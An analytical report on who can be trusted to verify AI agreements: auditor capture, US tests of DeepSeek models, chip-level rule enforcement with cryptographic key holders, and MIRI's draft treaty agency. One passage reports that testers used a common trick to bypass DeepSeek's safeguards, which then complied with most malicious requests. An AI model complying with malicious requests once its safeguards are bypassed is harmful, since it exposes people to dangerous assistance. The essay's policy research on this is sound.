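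A company that chooses its auditor can get a lenient one even if every auditor is honest. Suppose its controls are weak, but each auditing firm has an independent chance q of sincerely judging them adequate. If the company talks to k firms before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them would approve is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each audit firm independently has a 20% chance of approving a company, a company that approaches five firms has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. The public would see only the favourable report. Requiring companies to disclose every firm they had approached would help, but not letting them choose their auditors would help more.

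### Fees, careers and access

An industry can capture its auditors without bribing anyone. Auditors who want to keep a client, or to work for it later, have reason to soften their criticisms or drop any they are unsure of.

Fees are the most obvious pressure on auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

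In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably meets the second condition. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business leading the work, could come to depend on that money. Accenture also sells AI services to other companies and arranged in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's model, Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

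METR is funded mainly by donations, and its policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. Its closest ties to the industry are personal. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would not meet the rules for financial auditors, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR could keep staff with such ties off the relevant reviews, but advanced AI is a small field in which the people who understand it best tend to know each other.

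Inspectors' career prospects create a conflict of interest that is harder to avoid. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The bottom of the engineers' range is almost four times the top of the inspectors' range. A skilled AI inspector will therefore know that the companies they inspect could pay them much more.

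Copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on service would make this worse, because every AI inspector would eventually have to look for another job, most likely in the industry they had been inspecting. The Uppsala team also warns that the limit is already making the OPCW lose experience. A monitoring body could ban its staff from working for inspected companies for, say, two years after leaving, but it would have to pay them enough to accept the ban.

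Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a company may choose a different evaluator the year after a harsh report. METR is better placed than most because it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, METR would still have other work, and people would ask why the arrangement had ended. A new evaluator with a single client would not have this protection.

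### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays auditors makes them more honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to choose and pay their own private environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They followed 473 factories for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system, which gave each factory a randomly chosen auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

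Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but in the repeat measurements 59% did. Many false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. The reform would also be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would misbehave. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, while few groups could evaluate a leading model, and some of those groups have staff with friends at the company they would be assigned.

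Someone must also run the central fund. Companies could pay into it under rules they could not change alone, but the natural organiser is a government, which may have its own reasons to want a particular result.

### US tests of Chinese and American models

Since 2025, the US government has renamed its AI testing centre twice, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

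In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its staff downloaded the models, ran them on the centre's own servers, and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outscored the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance test. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

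Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The department that published the test was therefore also using it to promote American AI. Critics such as the software developer Eric Hartford objected that the centre had found no backdoor or spyware and had turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare.

The security results are still probably sound. DeepSeek's own developers had acknowledged in a *Nature* paper that month that people could get around its safeguards and obtain plans for explosives. In 2026, DeepSeek also admitted that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Because anyone can download the models, a laboratory in Beijing or Brasília can repeat the tests without asking Washington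 for access. The finding about narratives is weaker because American officials had to decide which statements counted as misleading.

The choice of what to test also matters, because an accurate report on a rival's faults can mislead if the same tester keeps quiet about faults at home. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. In June, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, which Hickok criticised in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release, but in early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about that framework. A Chinese official can therefore read what American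 testers found wrong with DeepSeek, but not how they now decide whether a new American model is safe.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the centre would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios also attended the December meeting at which the six companies agreed their deadlines. He would therefore oversee independent tests of models while helping to manage a voluntary agreement with the companies that make them.

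According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and his predecessor lasted only days. No one has published evidence that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders would have no way to notice such a change if the centre publishes nothing.

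### The UN panel, the Shanghai organisation and US–China talks

An international tester could avoid depending on one government, but none of the main forums on AI has the power to inspect anyone.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members, no more than two from any one country, serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on non-military AI. They have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The country with the leading AI companies thus opposed even a panel that only reviews and summarises research.

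In July 2025, China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and governments signed up to it a year later. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, not as an inspectorate. If it ever took on inspections, American companies would have the same reason to distrust it that Chinese companies have to distrust CAISSI.

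The United States and China opened an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. Talks like these could eventually lead to the joint tests of verification equipment that American and Chinese researchers want, because the two governments could agree on them without a UN vote.

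Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organisation rather than giving an existing one extra duties. They would model it on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, and have it remotely monitor electricity use, chip exports and other data, with on-site inspections as a backup. They leave open how to staff it. An inspectorate that paid OPCW salaries would struggle to recruit engineers from the companies it inspected.

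## Whether a trusted verifier becomes a centre of power

Making an AI verifier trustworthy might also make it worth seizing. If governments built an AI inspectorate that every side believed, its reports could trigger sanctions or justify a war, so anyone who secretly controlled it could bring about either. Some proposals would also give an international body, or a group of governments, the power to switch off other people's chips.

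### How trust could raise the value of control

A trusted verifier arguably becomes a centre of power because states act on its findings, it collects information that no single state has, and few outsiders can check its reports. Control of it therefore becomes more valuable as people trust it more. How far these claims hold depends on whether the verifier only reports or can also disable chips.

States often ignore what a monitoring body reports. For example, the IAEA exposed the forged papers from Niger, but this did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Someone who captures a body that only reports still has to persuade governments, some of which have their own intelligence services. If the body could also switch off data centres, its captor would not need to persuade anyone, because a valid command would work whether or not anyone believed the reason for it.

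The claim about information is stronger. An AI inspectorate would hold a register of every large cluster of chips and some record of what each one was doing. Chennery and colleagues found that past inspectorates tended to get access to broader areas, while states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. Even if nobody believed the inspectorate's reports, a spy inside it could benefit from its files, as the United States benefited from UNSCOM's. A switch changes this only slightly, by requiring the agency to know exactly where each chip is.

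Few governments could check the inspectorate's work, since even fewer have experts in chips and cryptography than have seismologists. The equipment Cankaya proposes would let two rivals check each other without trusting each other's electronics, but a country without its own equipment in the building would still have to believe one of them. If a captor used the switch to disable chips, their owner would know at once, whereas a false clearance could go undetected for years. A captor would therefore probably save the switch for a moment when a few weeks' advantage could be decisive, such as the start of a war.

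The conclusion about trust needs a qualification, because a would-be captor also cares about the chance of success. The monitor in the earlier calculation accuses 90% of guilty states and 5% of innocent ones, and observers initially think guilt is 10% likely. If they see no chance of capture, a false accusation raises their belief in guilt by 57 percentage points. Suppose instead that they think the monitor has been captured with probability c, and that an attempt at capture also succeeds with probability c.

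| Chance of capture (c) | Rise in belief after a false accusation | Average rise per attempt at capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 41 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 20 points | 4.0 points |
| 50% | 7 points | 3.4 points |

On these numbers, a monitor with a middling reputation is the most tempting target for capture. Capturing a highly trusted monitor would bring a larger gain, but it is also harder if the monitor deserves that trust. Undeserved trust is much more dangerous. If observers see no risk of capture but attempts would succeed 20% of the time, the average rise is 11 points, nearly three times the highest figure in the table.

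The risk of losing trust doesn't protect an agency from capture if it can disable chips. Disabling a rival's chips is worth just as much to whoever captures the agency whether or not anyone trusts it, so the only protection is making the agency difficult to capture. Trust matters earlier, because governments would give this power only to an agency they trusted.

### Chips that accept new rules

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a guarantee processor to each AI chip that could enforce rules automatically. For example, it could block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Governments would need to update the rules as AI changed, and whoever could update them would control the chips.

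In the basic design, a few major states or groups of states each hold a cryptographic key for signing updates. The processor accepts new rules or software only if every key holder has signed them. This makes it hard for one government to impose its politics on everyone, but it also lets the key holder least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be.

Each update also has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the device locks. Without expiry dates, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing the update that contains it.

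Requiring every key holder to sign updates is dangerous if chips lock without them. A state that holds a key could secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the next update. Within three months, every other country's chips would lock while its own kept running. Even if the other chips kept working, they would still be subject to rules that this state could prevent anyone from changing. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility could make the arrangement unacceptable to many important states.

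Their simplest remedy is to require fewer key holders to extend the current rules than to change them. If one signature is enough for an extension, no single holder can lock everyone's chips. But a holder could then sign a stricter update in public, secretly sign an extension of the old rules, and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with only three key holders, two could threaten to withhold an extension until the third gave them what they wanted.

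The chips could also prove remotely which version of the rules they were using, but a government could claim that the chips in its secret data centre had gone missing in transit. Another idea is to keep each holder's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

A guaranteed minimum of computing would make a lock less harmful. When a device's rules expired, it would fall back on a permanent basic set of rules that still let small clusters run anything. Authorities could also permanently approve certain uses, such as running models they had found safe, so a hospital could keep using its diagnostic software while governments argued. The guaranteed minimum would also stop key holders from censoring small models everywhere. However, it would be very hard to build into early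 versions of the chips, and it wouldn't satisfy a major state that wanted to develop advanced AI.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. This would prevent anyone from using an update to impose new burdens, but it would also prevent the rules from being tightened if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

### Verification without enforcement

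The most thorough remedy is to leave out the switch. The chips would produce proof of what they had done, and governments would use sanctions or other pressure against a state that cheated or refused to provide that proof. A state that secretly evaded the rules could then no longer force its rivals to follow them.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two arrangements with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, a race begins. The cheat wins it with probability P, winning is worth W, and the race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability D. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

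W × (1 − D) × P < 1

With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, P has to stay below 74% for the agreement to hold. Under verification alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps P fairly close to 50%. If the rules are built into the chips, the other side has to break those rules before it can race, and P could be much higher. At 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would probably fail.

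The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit on P falls to 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe, so cheating is more tempting than the model implies.

An agreement that relies on verification alone could collapse very suddenly, because each side would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could put them to forbidden uses the same day. Aarne and Petrie still think verification alone is likely to be more stable, unless a cheat could win decisively in the few hours before the others reacted, which they did not find plausible in April 2025.

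States that can't agree on limits could instead agree to warn each other of advances. War on the Rocks describes such a bargain, which would make surprises less damaging without restricting anyone. It is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Whoever captured the warning system would gain no power to shut anything down, but could still suppress a warning.

### Five key holders

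Governments that do want enforceable rules have to decide how many signatures a change requires. Suppose there are five key holders, and a captor has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each. If a change requires k signatures, the captor needs k holders to write the rules and 5 − k + 1 to block a change. (Aarne and Petrie give the number for blocking as n − k, which is one too few.) The chance of capturing all five is 0.1^5, or 0.001%, and the chance of capturing at least one is

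1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The table gives the same two probabilities for other thresholds. Its last two columns assume that three of the holders always act as one bloc, which the captor has a 10% chance of controlling.

| Signatures required | Captor can write the rules | Captor can block changes | Can write them, with a bloc of three | Can block them, with a bloc of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
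| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 11% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree looks like a good compromise if the holders are independent. But if three of them form a bloc, anyone who captures that bloc gains full control. Even without outside capture, the bloc can write rules against the other two holders, such as a rule that slows down a type of chip only one country uses. Major states would therefore insist on a veto, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and 1961, and accept the greater risk of deadlock.

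Extensions reduce that risk. If new rules require all five signatures, an extension of the old ones requires only three, and the holders are independent, a captor has a 0.001% chance of writing the rules and a 0.86% chance of locking everyone's chips. The captor still has a 41% chance of being able to keep the rules as they are. Outdated rules are usually less harmful than locked chips, unless someone has already found a way around them.

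Some designs also let governments disable specific chips by refusing them an operating licence. This would help against states that secretly use chips they have reported missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. With five such states, someone trying to capture the licensing system would have only a 0.001% chance of gaining the power to disable a rival's chips, but a 41% chance of gaining the power to license smuggled ones.

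All these figures assume that no single flaw compromises every key holder. If all five holders store their keys in the same type of device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the chance of capture under a unanimity rule rises from 0.001% to about 1%. Buying the devices from rival suppliers would reduce this risk, as it would for duplicate guarantee processors.

### Who can contest a finding

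A country that thinks the verifier has treated it unfairly needs a way to complain, but past treaties have been better at imposing duties than at providing one. A small team at a 2026 AI safety hackathon coded all 128 arms control agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database (2026) for inspection powers, reporting and compliance burdens, and rights to challenge a finding. Inspection powers and burdens rose almost together, but rights to challenge lagged behind both.

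The team also found that agreements between two parties had more inspection and heavier obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect. One member of the team worried that an AI inspectorate would give most countries a complaints procedure, while the few countries with the most computing power kept the authority to inspect and to define violations.

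The coding records whether a mechanism exists but not whom it affects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore looks mild, even though it requires inspections of the states that gave up nuclear weapons but not of the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. The close link between inspection and burden may also be partly trivial, because a treaty without inspections imposes few inspection-related duties. Chennery and colleagues found verification mechanisms in only 31 agreements from the same database.

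A treaty's text doesn't show how often states challenged findings or whether they succeeded. Powerful states can also resist in ways that no treaty lists, such as withholding their dues. The lag in formal rights therefore matters most to weak states, which have few other ways to resist.

### The agency in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would give an inspectorate very broad powers. The treaty is intended to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, because MIRI's leaders believe it would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) is meant as an illustration that experts and negotiators would revise.

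The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a site that the agency monitors. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be banned, and runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the agency's approval. If the agency didn't reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. It could also pause a run that showed worrying results.

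If the agency decided that it couldn't verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to turn them off. Its staff would also decide which AI research to ban, interview researchers, and monitor where those who used to work on restricted topics live and work.

Under the draft, the director-general could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The draft doesn't say whether the director-general could then make a very similar change.

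The Council's 15 members are the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. None has a veto. A meeting needs at least ten members, and a majority of those voting can confirm a change in the limits, so six votes would suffice at a meeting of ten. If a captor had an independent 10% chance of controlling each of the 15 governments, the chance of controlling at least eight would be about 0.003%. But governments on such councils tend to vote in alliances, and a few alliances could hold most of the seats.

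The draft puts some limits on the agency. The agency can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the Council raises the number. The inspected country and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, which protects against spies but could also let a guilty country delay an inspection by rejecting them. Two-thirds of the Council can dismiss the director-general.

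A country that disputes a finding, however, has to take its case to the same Council that approves inspections and appoints the director-general. The draft provides no independent court. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities.

Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take such action without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Members also promise not to treat a strike that meets the treaty's conditions as aggression. Capturing the agency would therefore be more useful for making a war look lawful than for starting one.

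*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a MIRI version with a different Council, which begins with only two members, the United States and China. Both have to agree on every new decision, and either can veto what the technical staff propose. Each also verifies compliance by its own means.

Someone with a 10% chance of controlling each government would have a 1% chance of controlling both and a 19% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block decisions. The United States and China might accept those odds, but other countries worry that the two will agree on rules that suit only themselves. The Council may invite other members to its discussions and may later expand, but until then they have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who has power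 over AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

### World government, lasting tyranny and an unverified race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers monitoring that would cover much more than chips. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks, for example, what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

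He argues that the world would need two abilities it lacks to survive every kind of black ball. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from causing mass destruction, and some global authority would need to be able to stop states from using such inventions against each other. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

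Bostrom does not recommend building this or say whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also notes that preventing catastrophe doesn't strictly require legitimacy, since in theory one superpower could prevent it by imposing its will on everyone else.

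Critics question whether the danger justifies such powers. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technology need not keep advancing. The first objection is weak because Bostrom's argument needs only a few such people, and one in a million would be about 8,000 worldwide. The second is stronger because stopping a dangerous technology could remove the need to watch everyone who might misuse it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

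AI doesn't yet require mass surveillance, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and governments can monitor those instead of people. This may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, training that takes 10,000 chips now would take 16 in about six years. An inspectorate would then have to monitor ever smaller computers or stop the research that makes them dangerous. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, partly because they think monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable. The agency they propose therefore has to keep track of researchers as well.

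Other writers fear that a tyranny with these tools would never end. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states had weakened partly because their leaders could see freer countries doing better, and that a world government would remove that comparison. Tom Davidson and his co-authors pointed out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace them.

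Their point also applies to inspectorates. The public learned that UNSCOM had been used for spying because people who knew about it talked. If AI did most of an inspectorate's analysis, fewer people would know enough to expose the inspectorate's capture.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use centralised chips and records of researchers for authoritarian ends, but they argue that the likely alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* (2026) adds that a coordinated slowdown requires a way to verify that everyone is following the same rules.

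This is a good argument for verification if the race is as dangerous as MIRI's researchers believe. It is weaker as a defence of every power in their draft, because governments could instead choose an inspectorate that only reports. The draft's powers also have no end date. The researchers want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades, and the agency would have a reason to keep finding danger because its existence depends on it.

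### Appeal, exit, expiry and rival verifiers

A verifier that can switch off a data centre's chips needs a fast appeals process, because the data centre loses work from the first day. Appeals can be slower when a body only reports, since governments can wait for the result before they act. José Bustani waited fifteen months for his judgment against the OPCW. A laboratory that went without chips for that long would be far behind its rivals, even if it won its appeal.

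An order to turn off chips should lapse within a week or two unless judges who don't depend on the Council confirm it. The chips should stay off while the judges decide, because a guilty owner could otherwise use that time to finish a forbidden training run. An innocent owner would lose a week or two of work, for which the agency could compensate them. But the judges would have to see secret evidence, so governments would also compete over who appointed them.

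The right to leave a treaty protects members from a captured agency less than it seems to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. To prevent anything similar, MIRI would require a year's notice and make the departing country surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them unusable. This would protect the other members from a country that cheats, but a country that wanted to leave because its rival had captured the agency would first have to give up this hardware under that agency's supervision, and could still face military strikes afterwards.

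Staying out of the treaty MIRI has drafted would be no easier than leaving it, because countries outside it would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. India, by contrast, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and still built nuclear weapons. Leaving is much more practical under an agreement that provides only for verification, since a state can stop providing proof that it is complying. The others would notice immediately and could stop complying too.

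Expiry dates help only if the right thing happens afterwards. The chips lock when Aarne and Petrie's rules expire, which gives power to anyone who refuses to sign. When a treaty expires, inspections usually end, which helps anyone with something to hide. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026), this removed the last binding transparency arrangement for the two countries' strategic forces, though on-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

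A better design would make some of an inspectorate's powers permanent and others temporary. Its right to count chips and publish findings could be permanent, while its power to disable chips could expire every two years unless the members renewed it. Anyone who captured the staff would then also have to win a vote to keep that power. A government that blocked the renewal would end the power to disable chips, but inspections would continue, unlike the work of the UN's North Korea panel, which Russia ended by blocking its renewal.

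Rival verifiers would make it easier to check the agency's findings. If the United States and China each verified compliance, as rivals did under the INF Treaty, either could expose a false finding by the agency. If both had to agree before anyone turned off a chip, a captured verifier couldn't order a shutdown alone, though it could protect an ally that had broken the rules by refusing to agree. Countries outside the two blocs could run a third verifier together. An Indonesian minister might trust a verifier run by India, Brazil and Indonesia more than one run by either superpower.

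Each additional verifier is another possible source of leaks. Under Cankaya's design, a third verifier would receive only hashes of the data, but its computer would still have to read some of the records inside the sealed room. Owners would therefore probably want to limit how many verifiers they admit.
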